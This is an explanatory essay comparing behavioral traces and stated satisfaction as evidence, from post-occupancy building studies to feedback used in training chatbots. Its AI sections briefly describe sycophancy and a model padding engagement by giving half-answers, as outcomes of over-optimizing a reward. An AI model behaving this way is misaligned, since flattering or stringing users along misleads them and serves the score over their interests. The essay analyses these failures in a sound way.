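# Behavioral traces versus stated satisfaction as training signals for AI

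## What people do and what they say as two kinds of evidence

People who make things for others can find out how well those things work by watching what people do with them or by asking. AI developers now do both on a very large scale and train their models on the results. A chatbot company, for example, may count which conversations users continue and collect the ratings they give. These two kinds of evidence often conflict, and a model trained on one can turn out quite different from a model trained on the other. From the 1960s on, researchers who study buildings found the same conflict between the wear on floors and the answers to questionnaires. Much of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from them and from the social scientists they read.

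Staff at Chicago's Museum of Science and Industry had to replace the floor tiles around an exhibit of hatching chicks every six weeks, while tiles in other parts of the museum lasted for years. This is the first example in *Unobtrusive Measures* (Webb, Campbell, Schwartz and colleagues, 1966), a book on social research methods that don't rely on interviews or questionnaires. The book treats the replacement rate as a measure of the exhibits' relative popularity, one that didn't require visitors to answer questions or intend to supply data.

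The worn floor is a behavioral trace, a record left by what someone did. An occupied seat, a click, and a continued chat are also traces. Stated satisfaction is what a person says about an experience when asked about it or invited to rate it. The museum would have collected stated satisfaction if it had asked visitors at the exit how they liked the chicks.

### Reading physical traces

John Zeisel, who wrote about research methods for designers, sorts the by-products of use into three types in *Observing Physical Traces*. Erosions are places where use has worn something away, such as the grass between a parking lot and the nearest door, or the top of a butcher's block. Leftovers are objects that remain after an activity, such as cigarettes in ashtrays, or open cans of food on the windowsills of a veterans' residence, which suggest that residents are eating soup in their rooms. Missing traces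 are absences where use would normally leave a mark, such as a glass wiped clean of fingerprints in detective fiction.

Wear can be a good or a bad sign. The grooves in the butcher's block show that the table is doing its job, while the path across the lawn may mean that the architect put the pavement in the wrong place, or only that people have found a new and reasonable way to walk. Zeisel tells observers to distinguish these cases, but they can't do so from the worn grass alone.

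People also rearrange their surroundings on purpose. In a 1969 study that Zeisel retells, the psychologist Robert Sommer found the chairs in a mental-hospital ward lined up side by side against the walls after the custodians had tidied up. Hours later, patients' relatives and friends had moved them into small groups, face to face. The visitors had shown what they wanted from the room without anyone asking, but only because the chairs could be moved. If the hospital had bolted them down, the visitors would have sat in rows and left no sign that they minded. What we can infer about a preference from a trace depends on the choice set, the options a person had when they acted.

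Researchers value traces because people can't easily make them look better than they are. To learn whether hospital attendants follow the fire rules, Zeisel advises counting the exits blocked by stretchers, since attendants may overstate their compliance in an interview. In a study of Boston schools, empty beer cans, playing cards and broken lights were the first sign that teenagers were using half-hidden corners as clubhouses at night. Symbaluk and Hall (2024), in *Unobtrusive Methods*, call a method reactive when the people under study respond to the questions, the researcher or the study itself. Examining people's trash is among the least reactive methods. Researchers at the University of Arizona's Garbage Project did this from 1973 to 2005 and found that people under-reported how much chips, bacon and alcohol they consumed and over-reported their cottage cheese, high-fibre cereal and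 skim milk.

Traces have their own limitations, though. Some activities leave more traces than others, which Zeisel calls selective deposit. Counting cans the next morning gives a fair idea of how much beer the teenagers drank, but a poker game may leave nothing. Existing traces also encourage people to leave new ones. Once a few people have worn a path across a lawn, others who would have gone around feel free to follow it, so a researcher who counts every crossing as an independent decision will overestimate how many people originally wanted a path there.

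### Post-occupancy evaluation

Building researchers combine the two kinds of evidence in post-occupancy evaluation, the systematic study of a building after people have lived or worked in it for some time. Vischer (2001), in *Post-Occupancy Evaluation*, reports that the term is also used more loosely for almost any effort to learn how a finished building performs, whether it has met expectations and how satisfied its users are. The practice grew out of North American, British and French studies, mostly from the 1960s and early 1970s, of government-subsidized housing and housing for disadvantaged groups. Researchers later extended it to courthouses, prisons and hospitals, and then to offices.

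In 1967 the architects Sim Van der Ryn and Murray Silverstein published *Dorms at Berkeley*, which Metropolis' *Going Beyond the Punchlist* describes as possibly the first formal example of post-occupancy evaluation. Universities were about to spend billions on student housing. Van der Ryn and Silverstein interviewed and surveyed students in the existing dormitories and observed their habits in detail. They reported both what residents did and what they said. Residents underused the public rooms, and many said they felt "stifled". Van der Ryn and Silverstein complained that their profession had no mechanism for checking planners' assumptions against how people used a building.

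Vischer notes that the field has no technique of its own and that people apply its name to anything from cost accounting to attitude surveys. The quickest tool is a questionnaire, which an architect can prepare, send out and review in a few hours. The Center for the Built Environment at the University of California, Berkeley, had gathered more than 100,000 responses from over 1,200 projects by the time Metropolis described its survey. Interviews and observation take longer. Observers may follow individual users around a building, or watch a whole site and code what they see with a fixed scheme. *Untapped Potential of Unobtrusive Observation for Studying Health Behaviors* draws on more than 1,000 hours of watching people in settings such as a new park.

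Thermometers, light meters and air-quality monitors measure conditions in a room, while a location tag on a nurse or a piece of mobile equipment records what somebody did, which makes its data a behavioral trace. Energy meters do some of both. The architecture firm Payette found that a university building in Washington used 10 to 15 percent more energy than the firm had predicted, and attributed most of the gap to people spending more time there than the model had assumed.

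Physical measurements of a building also cannot replace asking the people who use it. Researchers in a Canadian program surveyed users of about eight government buildings and compared their answers with measurements of air quality, temperature, lighting, noise and energy performance. According to Vischer, they identified seven conditions that affect how comfortable office workers feel. Each was somewhat related to the performance of the building's technical systems, but not directly or causally.

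A thorough evaluation, with on-site teams, interviews and direct measurement, can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Andrea Love of Payette told Metropolis she would be surprised if more than 1 percent of projects in the country got any evaluation. Clients who do pay tend to choose the survey. Janice Barnes, another practitioner, objects that a survey alone records a person's point of view at one moment and needs other data to support it.

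### Value, trace and report

Barnes's objection is an old one in social science. Webb and colleagues had many complaints about interviews: they intrude on the setting they are supposed to describe, they create attitudes as well as measure them, and they reach only people who are available and willing. But their main complaint was that researchers used interviews alone. They wanted to keep interviews and supplement them with other methods, which they acknowledged had serious flaws too.

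Their example was the galvanometer, which shows electric current by the movement of a needle. The needle also responds to gravity, inertia and friction, so makers counterweight it and set it in jeweled bearings until those forces hardly matter. Social scientists have no instrument that corrects so well for outside influences, so every measurement they take also reflects things they don't mean to measure.

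Three letters make the point easier to handle. Let V be the underlying value of an experience, meaning how good it was for the person. Let B be the behavioral trace and S the report, the person's stated satisfaction. Then

B = f(V, X)  and  S = g(V, Y)

where X is everything else that affects what people do (habit, say, or the choice set) and Y is everything else that affects what they say (mood, politeness, the wording of the question). Nobody observes V. An evaluator sees B or S or both, and works backward.

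In these terms, Webb and colleagues asked for a pair of measures that share V while X and Y differ. Agreement between what people do and what they say is reassuring only to the extent that the two could have gone wrong separately, as a simple example shows. Suppose B and S each equal V plus an error, the errors are unrelated to V, and V and both errors have the same variance. Either measure alone then has a correlation of about 0.71 with V. If the errors are also unrelated to each other, the correlation between B and S is only 0.5, but their average has a correlation of about 0.82 with V. If the errors are identical, B and S agree perfectly, but averaging them gains nothing and the correlation with V stays at about 0.71.

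The two measures also don't deserve equal weight by default. Webb and colleagues quote a remark that if a hundred witnesses swore no dog had passed, but there were dog tracks in the mud, nobody would believe the witnesses. They would weight each measure by how much irrelevant variation it is known to contain and how independent it is of the other measures' biases. This is good advice when somebody knows those quantities. V itself is also ambiguous, because "good for the person" could mean pleasant at the time or beneficial a year later, and measurement can't settle which meaning to use.

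### How an AI model learns from feedback

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. That makes it fluent but not especially helpful, so developers train it further on feedback. This feedback consists of signals, which are recorded quantities that stand for how good a reply was, such as a rater's choice between two replies, a click on a thumbs-up button, or whether the user kept talking.

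Training needs a score for far more replies than people will ever judge. Developers therefore often build a reward model, a second model trained to predict the feedback signal, whose score they then use to train the first. In the common version people compare two replies to the same request. The reward model gives each reply a number, r₁ and r₂, and the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

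1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50 percent chance of being chosen, and a response that leads by two points has a chance of about 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances fit the choices people made. When the signal is a single event, like a thumbs-up or another message from the user, the reward model can predict the probability of that event instead.

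The chatbot's model is then trained by reinforcement learning. It writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the chatbot's model so that high-scoring kinds of reply become more likely. This cycle repeats many times with no users involved, using the reward model's scores in place of their feedback.

The analogy with buildings is weaker here, because reading the wear on tiles doesn't change what visitors do, while reinforcement learning changes a model's behavior to raise the measure. If a museum paid its curators by tile wear, some would build better exhibits, but soon one would move the only restroom to the far side of the chicks so that more visitors had to walk past them. Over-optimization means pushing a measured score so far that the thing it stood for stops improving or gets worse. In the notation above, rewarding B can raise it through V or through X, rewarding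 S can raise it through V or through Y, and nothing in the training algorithm favors V. Training will also exploit errors in the reward model, which only estimates B or S.

The best-known result of training on stated approval is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The worry about training on traces is usually about engagement, which is how much people use a product, measured by frequency, duration or return visits. A chatbot could increase engagement by being useful, but also by giving half an answer so that the user has to ask for the rest. Flattery may well raise both approval and engagement, as in the toy case where the two signals have identical errors.

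### From a continued chat to a delayed verdict

An architect has to pay for every observation, whereas a chatbot's software logs traces as it runs. Mark Selby's essay *Contrived Observation* follows this kind of evidence from the museum floor to the internet, and quotes the sociologist Raymond Lee, who wrote in 2000 that online activity can be logged accurately and "free of reactivity bias". That may be true where users forget about the log, but it removes only one item in X.

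When a tenant asks a chatbot for a letter disputing a rent increase, six common signals might follow, ranging roughly from pure behavioral traces to considered opinions.

| Signal | What the tenant does | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing | Sends another message | Trace; could show interest, or a first reply that missed the point |
| Copying | Copies the letter out of the chat | Trace; suggests a plan to use the text |
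| Returning | Opens the chatbot again a week later | Trace, with time to have learned how the letter went |
| Thumbs-up | Clicks the approval button under the letter | Stated; a momentary rating |
| Survey answer | Scores the product from 1 to 5 when a pop-up asks | Stated; how reflective depends on the question and the effort |
| Delayed verdict | Says whether the letter helped, once the landlord has replied | Stated; a reflective judgment |

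The thumbs-up is a stated signal because the tenant means it as a message about quality. It is the stated signal people most often mistake for behavior, since it is a click and can be logged alongside the copying and the return visit. It is also a momentary rating, given with little thought. The tenant presses the button because the letter sounds firm and well informed, quite possibly before checking that the law it cites exists.

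Most users may also never press a feedback button, and those who do are self-selected. Building managers see the same pattern. David Lehrer of the Berkeley center told Metropolis that people can complain whenever they want, but nobody phones to say that the temperature is great. A survey sent to every occupant at least invites the contented ones to answer.

A reflective judgment is a stated signal given after time, information or deliberation, but not necessarily all three. A paid rater who spends twenty minutes looking up the tenancy law deliberates without ever learning what the landlord did, while the tenant finds out but may not deliberate. The table is therefore not ordered by accuracy. A return visit can carry more information about V than a thumbs-up if the tenant came back because the letter worked, and a delayed verdict can be wrong if the letter was sound but the landlord was stubborn.

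## Building studies that compared use with satisfaction

Few building researchers have recorded what people did in a space and then asked the same people how they liked it. Most collected one kind of evidence and inferred the other, or compared one group's behavior with another group's answers, which makes a gap between use and satisfaction hard to interpret. For example, if some people fill a plaza at lunchtime and others complain about crowds, that doesn't show that anyone is using a place they dislike.

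### Counting sitters in New York plazas

The best-known claim that use and stated preferences conflict comes from William H. Whyte, who founded a small research group, the Street Life Project, in 1970. Since 1961, New York had let developers add ten square feet of office space beyond the normal limit for each square foot of plaza they built. By 1972 the city had gained some 20 acres of open space, but most of the plazas were nearly empty. In *The Social Life of Small Urban Spaces*, Whyte (1980) puts the average at four sitters per 1,000 square feet in the middle of the lunch hour on a sunny day.

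His team studied 16 plazas and three small parks. They filmed with time-lapse cameras, mapped where people sat, and asked users where they worked, how often they came and what they thought of the place. Peak counts ranged from 160 sitters at 77 Water Street to 17 at 280 Park Avenue. The plazas were otherwise fairly alike. Almost all were on major avenues, close to bus stops and subway stations, with plenty of people walking past.

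Whyte considered several possible reasons why some plazas drew more people than others. He thought sunlight might be the main one, and his early films seemed to support this, but later ones didn't. Urban designers wanted a rule against long, narrow plazas, yet one of the five most popular sitting places in the city was little more than a long, narrow indentation in a building. Size didn't explain the counts either. The amount of sittable space matched them most closely, and Whyte concluded, a little sheepishly, that people sit where there are places to sit. He acknowledged that he couldn't be sure of cause and effect without a control. In May 1975, New York adopted a new open-space zoning code that included his recommendations.

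Whyte's criticism of questionnaires grew out of a study of street conversations. His team filmed busy corners and plotted every conversation that lasted a minute or longer to see how far people would step aside to talk. Most stayed in the middle of the pedestrian flow, where the crowd jostled them. At the Seagram Building, people picnicked on the steps where the main walking routes met. Observers in Copenhagen and at an Australian shopping center found similar bunching. Yet Whyte writes that people describe the places they like with words such as "escape," "oasis" and "retreat." He concluded that questionnaire answers can be very misleading and that behavior shows a different priority.

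The films are good evidence of where people stand and sit, but weaker evidence against questionnaires. Whyte asks how many people would say they like sitting in the middle of a crowd. The rhetorical question is fair, but he doesn't tally any answers or compare what a sitter said with what that same sitter did. The cameras also filmed only people who had come to the plaza, and office workers who wanted an oasis may have eaten lunch somewhere else.

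Some of Whyte's own counts fit what people told him. He thought off-peak use often showed preferences better, because in a packed plaza people sit wherever they can. At the Seagram Building, a rear ledge under the trees had a moderate but steady number of sitters while other ledges were empty. It looked like the least crowded spot on the plaza, but over time it was the most used. People who asked for a retreat could have meant that ledge. A count at one o'clock and a count over the whole day would therefore support different conclusions about whether people like crowds.

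Comfort was even harder to judge from head counts. The front ledge at the Seagram Building rose from 7 inches at one end to 44 at the other, and Whyte expected months of observation to show which height people preferred, but they sat evenly along almost all of it. The benches at General Motors plaza were 24 inches deep, and people normally sat on only one side. On Sundays tourists filled both sides, perched stiffly on the front edge, so a count of sitters would have made the benches look best on the day they were least comfortable.

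Whyte's partial remedy was to look at who came as well as how many. At five of the most-used plazas, about 45 percent of people were in groups, compared with 32 percent at five of the least used. People who arrive together or arrange to meet have usually chosen the place, whereas a lone sitter may have stopped at the nearest ledge. Whyte also thought women chose their seats more carefully than men, so he took a low share of women as a sign that something was wrong with a plaza. Both indicators give more weight to people who had a real choice.

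### Taking down office walls

Companies that replace cubicles with open floors usually hope that employees will talk to each other more. In *The impact of the 'open' workspace on human collaboration*, Bernstein and Turban (2018) tested whether this happens at the headquarters of two Fortune 500 multinationals, which they call OpenCo1 and OpenCo2.

At OpenCo1, 52 employees, roughly 40 percent of those affected by the move, agreed to wear an electronic badge. An infrared sensor detected whom the wearer was facing. Microphones registered when people were talking but not what they said, and other sensors tracked movement and location. Bernstein and Turban counted a face-to-face interaction when two or more badges faced each other within 10 meters and picked up alternating speech. The interaction ended when any of these conditions failed for more than five seconds. Participants wore the badges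 for 15 workdays before the redesign and another 15 roughly three months later, at the same point in the company's quarterly cycle. The company supplied email and instant-message records for the same days.

Participants spent about 5.8 hours a day in face-to-face interaction before the redesign and about 1.7 hours afterward, a fall of 72 percent. They sent each other 56 percent more emails and 67 percent more instant messages. Executives told the researchers that productivity had declined by the company's own measures, but described the decline only in general terms.

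OpenCo1 is good evidence that people talked less, but the size of that fall is uncertain. Interaction fell by an average of 3,774 minutes per participant over 15 days, with a standard error of 1,607. A rough 95 percent range runs from a loss of about 600 minutes to a loss greater than the 5,266 minutes participants had to begin with.

The OpenCo2 study gave a firmer estimate. One hundred employees, about 45 percent of those on one floor, wore badges for eight weeks before and eight weeks after the change. Their seats stayed about two meters apart, but they lost the dividers and now shared tables of six to eight. Face-to-face time fell by 67 or 71 percent, depending on the statistical model, while email rose by 22 to 50 percent. Among the pairs of colleagues Bernstein and Turban tracked, 643 spent less time face to face and 141 spent more.

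The participants were volunteers, although personnel records at OpenCo1 showed no differences between them and colleagues who declined. A bigger problem is that neither study had a control floor. Everyone at OpenCo1 moved at the same time, and the researchers followed only one floor at OpenCo2, so a reorganization or a new messaging policy in the same months could have contributed to the drop in face-to-face interaction. Such coincidences are less likely to have produced similar drops at two companies. The definition of an interaction also excluded neighbors who chatted while looking at their screens, because they weren't facing each other. Bernstein and Turban varied the distance, time lag and speaking pattern in their definition, and the results held.

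The researchers measured interaction, not satisfaction. They interpret the fall in face-to-face interaction as withdrawal, arguing that employees protected their privacy by emailing when others could have watched or overheard a conversation. That is plausible, but the badge data can't show whether employees sent messages because they felt exposed or because they could now see that a colleague was busy and didn't want to interrupt.

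Open-plan workers' ratings of their offices come from different people in different buildings. In *Workspace satisfaction*, Kim and de Dear (2013) analyzed 42,764 survey responses from 303 office buildings, gathered by the Center for the Built Environment at Berkeley. Respondents rated 15 aspects of their workspace, and the workspace as a whole, from −3 (very dissatisfied) to +3 (very satisfied). About two thirds worked in some kind of open plan, which Kim and de Dear define to include cubicles.

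Open-plan workers were no more satisfied with the ease of interacting with colleagues than people in private offices, who rated it +1.7 on average. They were much less satisfied with sound privacy, the ability to talk without neighbors overhearing. Its average rating was −1.5 in cubicles and −1.1 in offices with few or no partitions. More than half of cubicle workers gave it one of the two lowest ratings.

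Kim and de Dear then estimated how far being satisfied or dissatisfied with each aspect moved an open-plan worker's overall rating. Satisfaction with ease of interaction raised it by 0.21 points. Dissatisfaction with noise lowered it by 0.41, with sound privacy by 0.20 and with visual privacy by 0.46. For a worker who gains the benefit and suffers all the drawbacks, the net effect is

0.21 − 0.41 − 0.20 − 0.46 = −0.86

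The −0.86 may partly reflect who gets which kind of office, since it comes from comparing different people at one time, none of whom moved between kinds. Private offices tend to go to senior staff, who may be happier at work for other reasons, and the database has no job category for three quarters of respondents.

The badge data and the surveys nevertheless agree, and both go against the designers' belief. The badges recorded less conversation after the walls came down, and the surveys found no greater satisfaction with interaction in offices with fewer walls. The agreement is somewhat more convincing because the two methods have such different weaknesses. But they measured different things, and a survey might have missed what happened at OpenCo1. In every type of office Kim and de Dear studied, only 5 to 8 percent of people were clearly dissatisfied with ease of interaction. If OpenCo1's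 employees were similar, a survey after the redesign could have turned up many complaints about noise without revealing that face-to-face conversation had collapsed.

### Switching places in activity-based offices

In an activity-based office, nobody has an assigned desk. Employees choose among spaces such as quiet rooms, meeting areas and open desks, and the designers assume employees will move whenever their task changes. If the idea works, people who switch often should like the office more than people who stay put. Hoendervanger, De Been and colleagues (2016) described *Flexibility in use* as the first study to examine this relationship.

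The study used questionnaires from 3,189 workers at seven organizations, excluding anyone who still had their own desk. The same workers reported how often they usually switched between workplaces and graded the office concept, its support for their productivity and its pleasantness from 1 to 10.

Only 4 percent said they switched several times a day, and 48 percent said they switched less than once a week or never. Around 40 percent gave the office a 5 or lower, which is a failing grade in Dutch schools. Across the whole sample, Hoendervanger and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between switching and any of the three grades, although the relationship with the grade for the office concept came close (p = 0.06). The grades differed much more clearly between buildings.

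The 4 percent who switched several times a day graded the office concept and its support for productivity about 0.7 points above average. But satisfaction didn't rise steadily with switching. People who switched once a day graded the office concept 0.82 points below average, though they were only about 1 percent of the sample and the difference could be chance.

Workers' reasons for moving help explain the weak relationship. Among those who switched several times a day, 90 percent said they moved because another workplace suited their activity better. Those who switched less than once a week most often moved because someone had taken their favorite place. Both kinds of move would look the same in a log of desk changes.

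Hoendervanger and colleagues suggest that encouraging people to switch might make them more satisfied, but their data can't establish that. Frequent switchers also spent more time in meetings and outside the office, so they may simply have had jobs that suited the design. The study also measured use by asking employees to estimate their own habits. The researchers acknowledge that people probably do much of this automatically and can't recall it accurately, and they recommend direct observation, diaries or repeated questions during the day. An employee who approves of flexible working might both overstate how often they move and rate the office generously.

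Later studies added detail but still relied on workers' reports rather than logs of their behavior. Hoendervanger, Ernst and colleagues (2018), in *Individual differences in satisfaction with activity-based work environments*, surveyed 551 workers at seven Dutch organizations. Those who moved around the office more were more satisfied, while those with a strong need for privacy were less satisfied. *Perceived Fit and User Behavior in Activity-Based Work Environments* (2022) used experience sampling, in which people answer short questions repeatedly during the day, a method that depends less on memory than a single questionnaire does. Workers felt that their setting fitted the task better when they did concentrated work alone in closed spaces. Switching settings more often also went with better fit, but only among people who seldom changed activity. This is odd because activity-based offices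 are meant for people whose work varies.

Perceived fit is related to satisfaction but not identical to it. In a field study and a virtual-reality experiment, *Perceived fit in activity-based work environments and its impact* links better fit to greater satisfaction with the workplace. Fit was worst for privacy-minded people who had to do complex work in an open setting. These people have a reason to move, but they may stay if the quiet rooms are full. Hoendervanger and colleagues had no figures on how many settings of each type were free, so they couldn't tell whether people who didn't switch were content or had nowhere suitable to go.

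### Unused controls and the stories behind them

Someone who never opens an office window may be comfortable, or may not know that it opens. Julia Day of Washington State University and William O'Brien of Carleton University argue that researchers should collect occupants' accounts of why they use a building as they do, alongside measurements and multiple-choice surveys. According to BuildingGreen's *Collecting Stories to Improve Design*, one of their cases was a green-certified academic building with signals that showed when opening or closing the windows would help with the temperature. Occupants ignored the signals, and interviews showed that they didn't know the signals were about the windows or that the windows could be opened.

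A sensor on those windows would have recorded almost no use, and an engineer might have concluded that people preferred mechanical ventilation. But they had never made that choice, because people can choose only among options that are physically available and that they know about.

Another occupant worked above a busy street, and her room became too warm if she closed the window to keep out the noise. A sensor would record the closed window and a simple survey might record her discomfort, but the building manager couldn't learn from either that traffic was the cause. Day and O'Brien heard other reasons for behavior that wouldn't appear in a log, including concern for colleagues' comfort and whether occupants paid for the energy.

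Stories like these are very useful because they come from the people whose behavior needs explaining. They show that an interpretation of behavioral traces can be wrong, but not how often. For example, one interview can't establish how many of a city's closed windows are closed because of traffic.

### Forgiveness in green buildings

Occupants sometimes praise a building as a whole while finding fault with its parts. Leaman and Bordass (2007), in *Are users more tolerant of ‘green’ buildings?*, call this forgiveness. They used occupant surveys from 177 buildings in Britain, about half of them designed with lower environmental impact as a goal. Respondents rated comfort overall and, separately, the temperature in summer and winter, the air in summer and winter, the lighting and the noise. For each building, Leaman and Bordass calculated

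forgiveness = average score for comfort overall / average of the six separate scores

A building that scores 4.6 for overall comfort and averages 4.0 on the six conditions has a forgiveness score of 1.15. A score above 1 suggests that occupants are making allowances. Naturally ventilated buildings averaged 1.15, and air-conditioned buildings averaged 1.05.

Leaman and Bordass compared green buildings with conventional ones on 12 summary ratings, such as comfort overall, lighting overall and health, and the green buildings scored better on ten. Only eight of 21 more detailed ratings showed a difference, and not all of those favored the green buildings, which had more glare from the sun and sky and more background noise. Leaman and Bordass attribute this contrast to context, saying that people put up with shortcomings in a building that gives them a view, some daylight and a window they can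 open, especially if they understand how the building is supposed to work.

Occupants liked the green buildings despite faults that they reported themselves. Leaman and Bordass compared two kinds of answer from the same occupants, and their index uses no measurements of temperature or light. The index therefore shows that stated satisfaction depends on whether the question concerns the whole building or its parts, but it can't show which answer is closer to the truth. The sample also wasn't random, and Leaman and Bordass suspect that green buildings got better ratings for design and image partly because they were newer.

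Occupants' attitudes may also matter. In *Green occupants for green buildings*, Deuble and de Dear (2012) found that people with stronger environmental concern were more forgiving of buildings, particularly those with green features such as natural ventilation. They left open whether the concern caused the forgiveness.

Leaman and Bordass say less about behavior, but their findings show why empty seats are hard to interpret. In one poor air-conditioned building, occupants told researchers that conditions made them more likely to take lunch breaks, spend time away from their desks and go home on time. None admitted to staying away from work, which Leaman and Bordass find people reluctant to discuss. In other offices, the prized window seats went to senior managers, who were often elsewhere. An empty desk can therefore mean that its occupant is avoiding an unpleasant room, or that a desirable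 seat belongs to someone who is often in meetings.

Healey (2013), in *Unforgivable*, applied the forgiveness index to a building where she had reason to expect a high score, a small green office in Brisbane whose tenants worked in environmental management and conservation. The air conditioning broke down frequently, most often in summer. Twenty-two of the 38 occupants completed the survey, and the building ranked in the bottom fifth of the database for self-assessed productivity. But its forgiveness score was 1.06, higher than that of 62 percent of other buildings.

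Healey interviewed 11 of the occupants and found very little forgiveness among them. Most said the breakdowns and poor ventilation made the building uncomfortable for much of the year, and some were left with a low opinion of green buildings in general. The index had measured not goodwill but the fact that occupants rated the building as a whole slightly less poorly than its parts.

The interviews also showed that dislike of the air conditioning led occupants both to open the windows often and to switch the air conditioning off. Occupants had full control of the windows, which were among the devices they used most. One explained that they usually opened them only "because the air conditioning's not working," so the heavy use was not good evidence that the building's natural ventilation design had succeeded. In winter, occupants often switched the air conditioning off because it blew cold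 air from the floor.

Healey came closer than most researchers to observing use and satisfaction together. On one winter day, she recorded window positions and the state of the air conditioning while 16 people rated their comfort. Nine of them found the temperature unacceptable, but the windows were closed throughout, so she had no variation in use to compare with the ratings.

### A field that mostly asks

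None of these researchers matched a continuous record of behavior with satisfaction ratings from the same people. Whyte recorded behavior, as did Bernstein and Turban, while Kim and de Dear analyzed satisfaction ratings, as did Leaman and Bordass. Hoendervanger and colleagues obtained both from the same workers, but relied on the workers' own reports of their behavior. The claim that people's use of buildings contradicts what they say about them therefore has less direct support than its popularity suggests.

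Most of the field relies on surveys, and the largest collections contain little else. In *Lessons learned from 20 years of CBE's occupant surveys* (2021), Lindsay Graham, Thomas Parkinson and Stefano Schiavon reviewed answers to the Berkeley center's survey from more than 90,000 people in about 900 buildings. They found that 68 percent were satisfied with their workspace. People were most satisfied with ease of interaction (75 percent), followed by the amount of light. They were most dissatisfied with sound privacy (54 percent), followed by temperature (39 percent) and noise (34 percent). These findings match Kim and de Dear's, but both analyses draw on the same survey program, so the match isn't independent confirmation.

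The center's survey yields much more detail about failures than about successes because only respondents who express dissatisfaction get follow-up questions. In Buildings & Cities' *What Have We Learnt from 20 Years of Occupant Surveys?*, Graham and colleagues propose adding questions about what works well. They also recommend pairing shorter surveys on phones and wearable devices with sensors that record when people occupy a space, which would produce the matched data on use and satisfaction that the field lacks.

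Asking people what they intend to do is a poor substitute for observing what they do. Andrews, Day and Agee (2023), in *Methods to Obtain the Occupant Perspective*, cite a review of psychological research in which intentions predicted measured behavior only about a third of the time. Like Webb and colleagues, they recommend combining self-reports with observation.

Every combination of high or low use and high or low satisfaction occurs. The least obvious is low use with high satisfaction. *Productivity in Buildings*, a review of two decades of occupant surveys, reports that people who come in once or twice a week usually rate a building more highly than those who are there all five days. They may escape the building's worst conditions, or have jobs that let them avoid bad days. In all four cases below, people reported their own use.

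| Use | Satisfaction | Case | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Workers who switch places several times a day in activity-based offices | Same people, one questionnaire; about 0.7 points above average on two of three grades (Hoendervanger and colleagues) |
| High | Low | Windows in the Brisbane office, opened mainly when the air conditioning failed | Same people, in interviews (Healey) |
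| Low | High | People who use a building only once or twice a week | A general pattern that investigators saw in occupant surveys (*Productivity in Buildings*) |
| Low | Low | Air conditioning in the Brisbane office, often switched off in winter because of cold drafts | Same people, in interviews (Healey) |

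## Why use and stated satisfaction diverge

There are usually ordinary reasons why people use something heavily but dislike it, or like it but rarely use it. Most of the reasons that apply to buildings also apply to feeds and chatbots. In the earlier notation, B and S can diverge because something in X changes what people do, because something in Y changes what they say, or because the experience changes the person and therefore V.

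Economists have long argued about this because for decades they relied almost entirely on behavior. Under the theory of revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson set out in 1938, someone who takes an apple when they could have had a pear prefers the apple, so nobody needs to ask them. *Debiasing or regularisation?* describes the consensus that followed. Economists assumed that preferences were complete, consistent, unaffected by irrelevant details of the situation, and revealed in choice, so they could treat choices as a measure of welfare. From the 1980s on, behavioral economists found systematic patterns in real choices that violated the assumptions of consistency and independence from context.

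Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, distinguish revealed preferences, the tastes that would explain what a person did, from normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. They think the two often coincide, as when a ten-year-old picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla. They expect a gap when people passively accept a default, face complicated options, have little experience of the choice, are targeted by marketing, or must weigh benefits and drawbacks that arrive at different times. All five conditions could apply to someone scrolling through a feed on a new phone.

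### What changes the trace

People can only use the options they have and know about, so limited options can raise or lower recorded use. The office workers who didn't know their windows opened left them closed, and an employee whose company pays for only one chatbot will appear loyal to it in the usage data.

Habit keeps B the same after V has changed, and defaults have much the same effect. Beshears and colleagues describe four companies that changed how employees joined the retirement savings plan. When employees had to sign up, 25 to 43 percent had joined six months after being hired. When the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out, 86 to 96 percent were in the plan. An economist who saw only one of these records would badly misjudge how many employees wanted to save. Another firm required new hires to choose either way, and its enrollment rate was between the two, somewhat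 closer to the automatic one. A worker who sits at the same shared desk every morning, or a phone owner who always opens the preinstalled assistant, may also be following a default.

The cost of acting or leaving also inflates B for whatever a person already has. Beshears and colleagues give a small calculation that shows why even a modest cost can matter for a long time. Suppose that switching to a better chatbot takes 4 units of effort on the day and brings 6 units of benefit the day after, and that the user gives anything in the future half the weight of the present. If the user plans the switch for next week, both amounts lie in the future, so the plan looks worthwhile:

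−½ × 4 + ½ × 6 = +1

When the day arrives, the effort counts in full:

−4 + ½ × 6 = −1

A dissatisfied user may stay with a chatbot because they keep putting off switching. Similarly, at one company, two thirds of survey respondents said they were saving too little. A third of them planned to raise their contributions within two months, but almost none did. Tenants also stay in apartments they dislike because they put off moving, and a chatbot user with a year of saved conversations has even more to lose by switching.

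People who quit a service disappear from the record, which raises the recorded average. If five users spend 10 minutes a day on a service and five spend 30, the average is 20 minutes. If the lighter users leave in disgust, the average rises to 30 although nobody uses it more. Whyte's plaza films had this limitation, and so does a chat log, which holds no messages from people who gave up on the chatbot. This complicates the otherwise sensible advice of Beshears and colleagues to give more weight to experienced people's choices. New credit-card holders, for example, pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, mostly because they haven't yet learned to avoid them. But the experienced users in a usage log are also the ones who chose to stay.

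Temptation raises B without raising V, at least as people judge V on reflection. Beshears and colleagues cite a US survey in which 70 percent of smokers said they wanted to quit, and 41 percent had stopped for at least a day in the previous year before starting again. Milder cases include an office worker who means to take the stairs but takes the elevator, and a user who means to ask a companion chatbot one question before bed but is still typing an hour later.

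### Two selves and one feed

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model mathematically how temptation affects engagement data. They compare a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it, when the guest may have been hoping the chips would go away. The platform in their model aims to make users happy but can observe only how long they stay, so its mistakes don't come from pursuing advertising money.

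The user consumes items such as posts or videos one after another. An impulsive self and a deliberate self share control, and four numbers describe how a session goes:

- v is the average value of an item to the deliberate self while that self still wants more.
- W is the value of whatever else the person could have done in the time one item takes.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the deliberate self wants another. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.
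- p is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self, in which case the user goes straight on to the next one without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness."

If an item doesn't appeal to the impulsive self, the deliberate self decides whether to stay. It also decides whether to open the feed, knowing how visits turn out on average.

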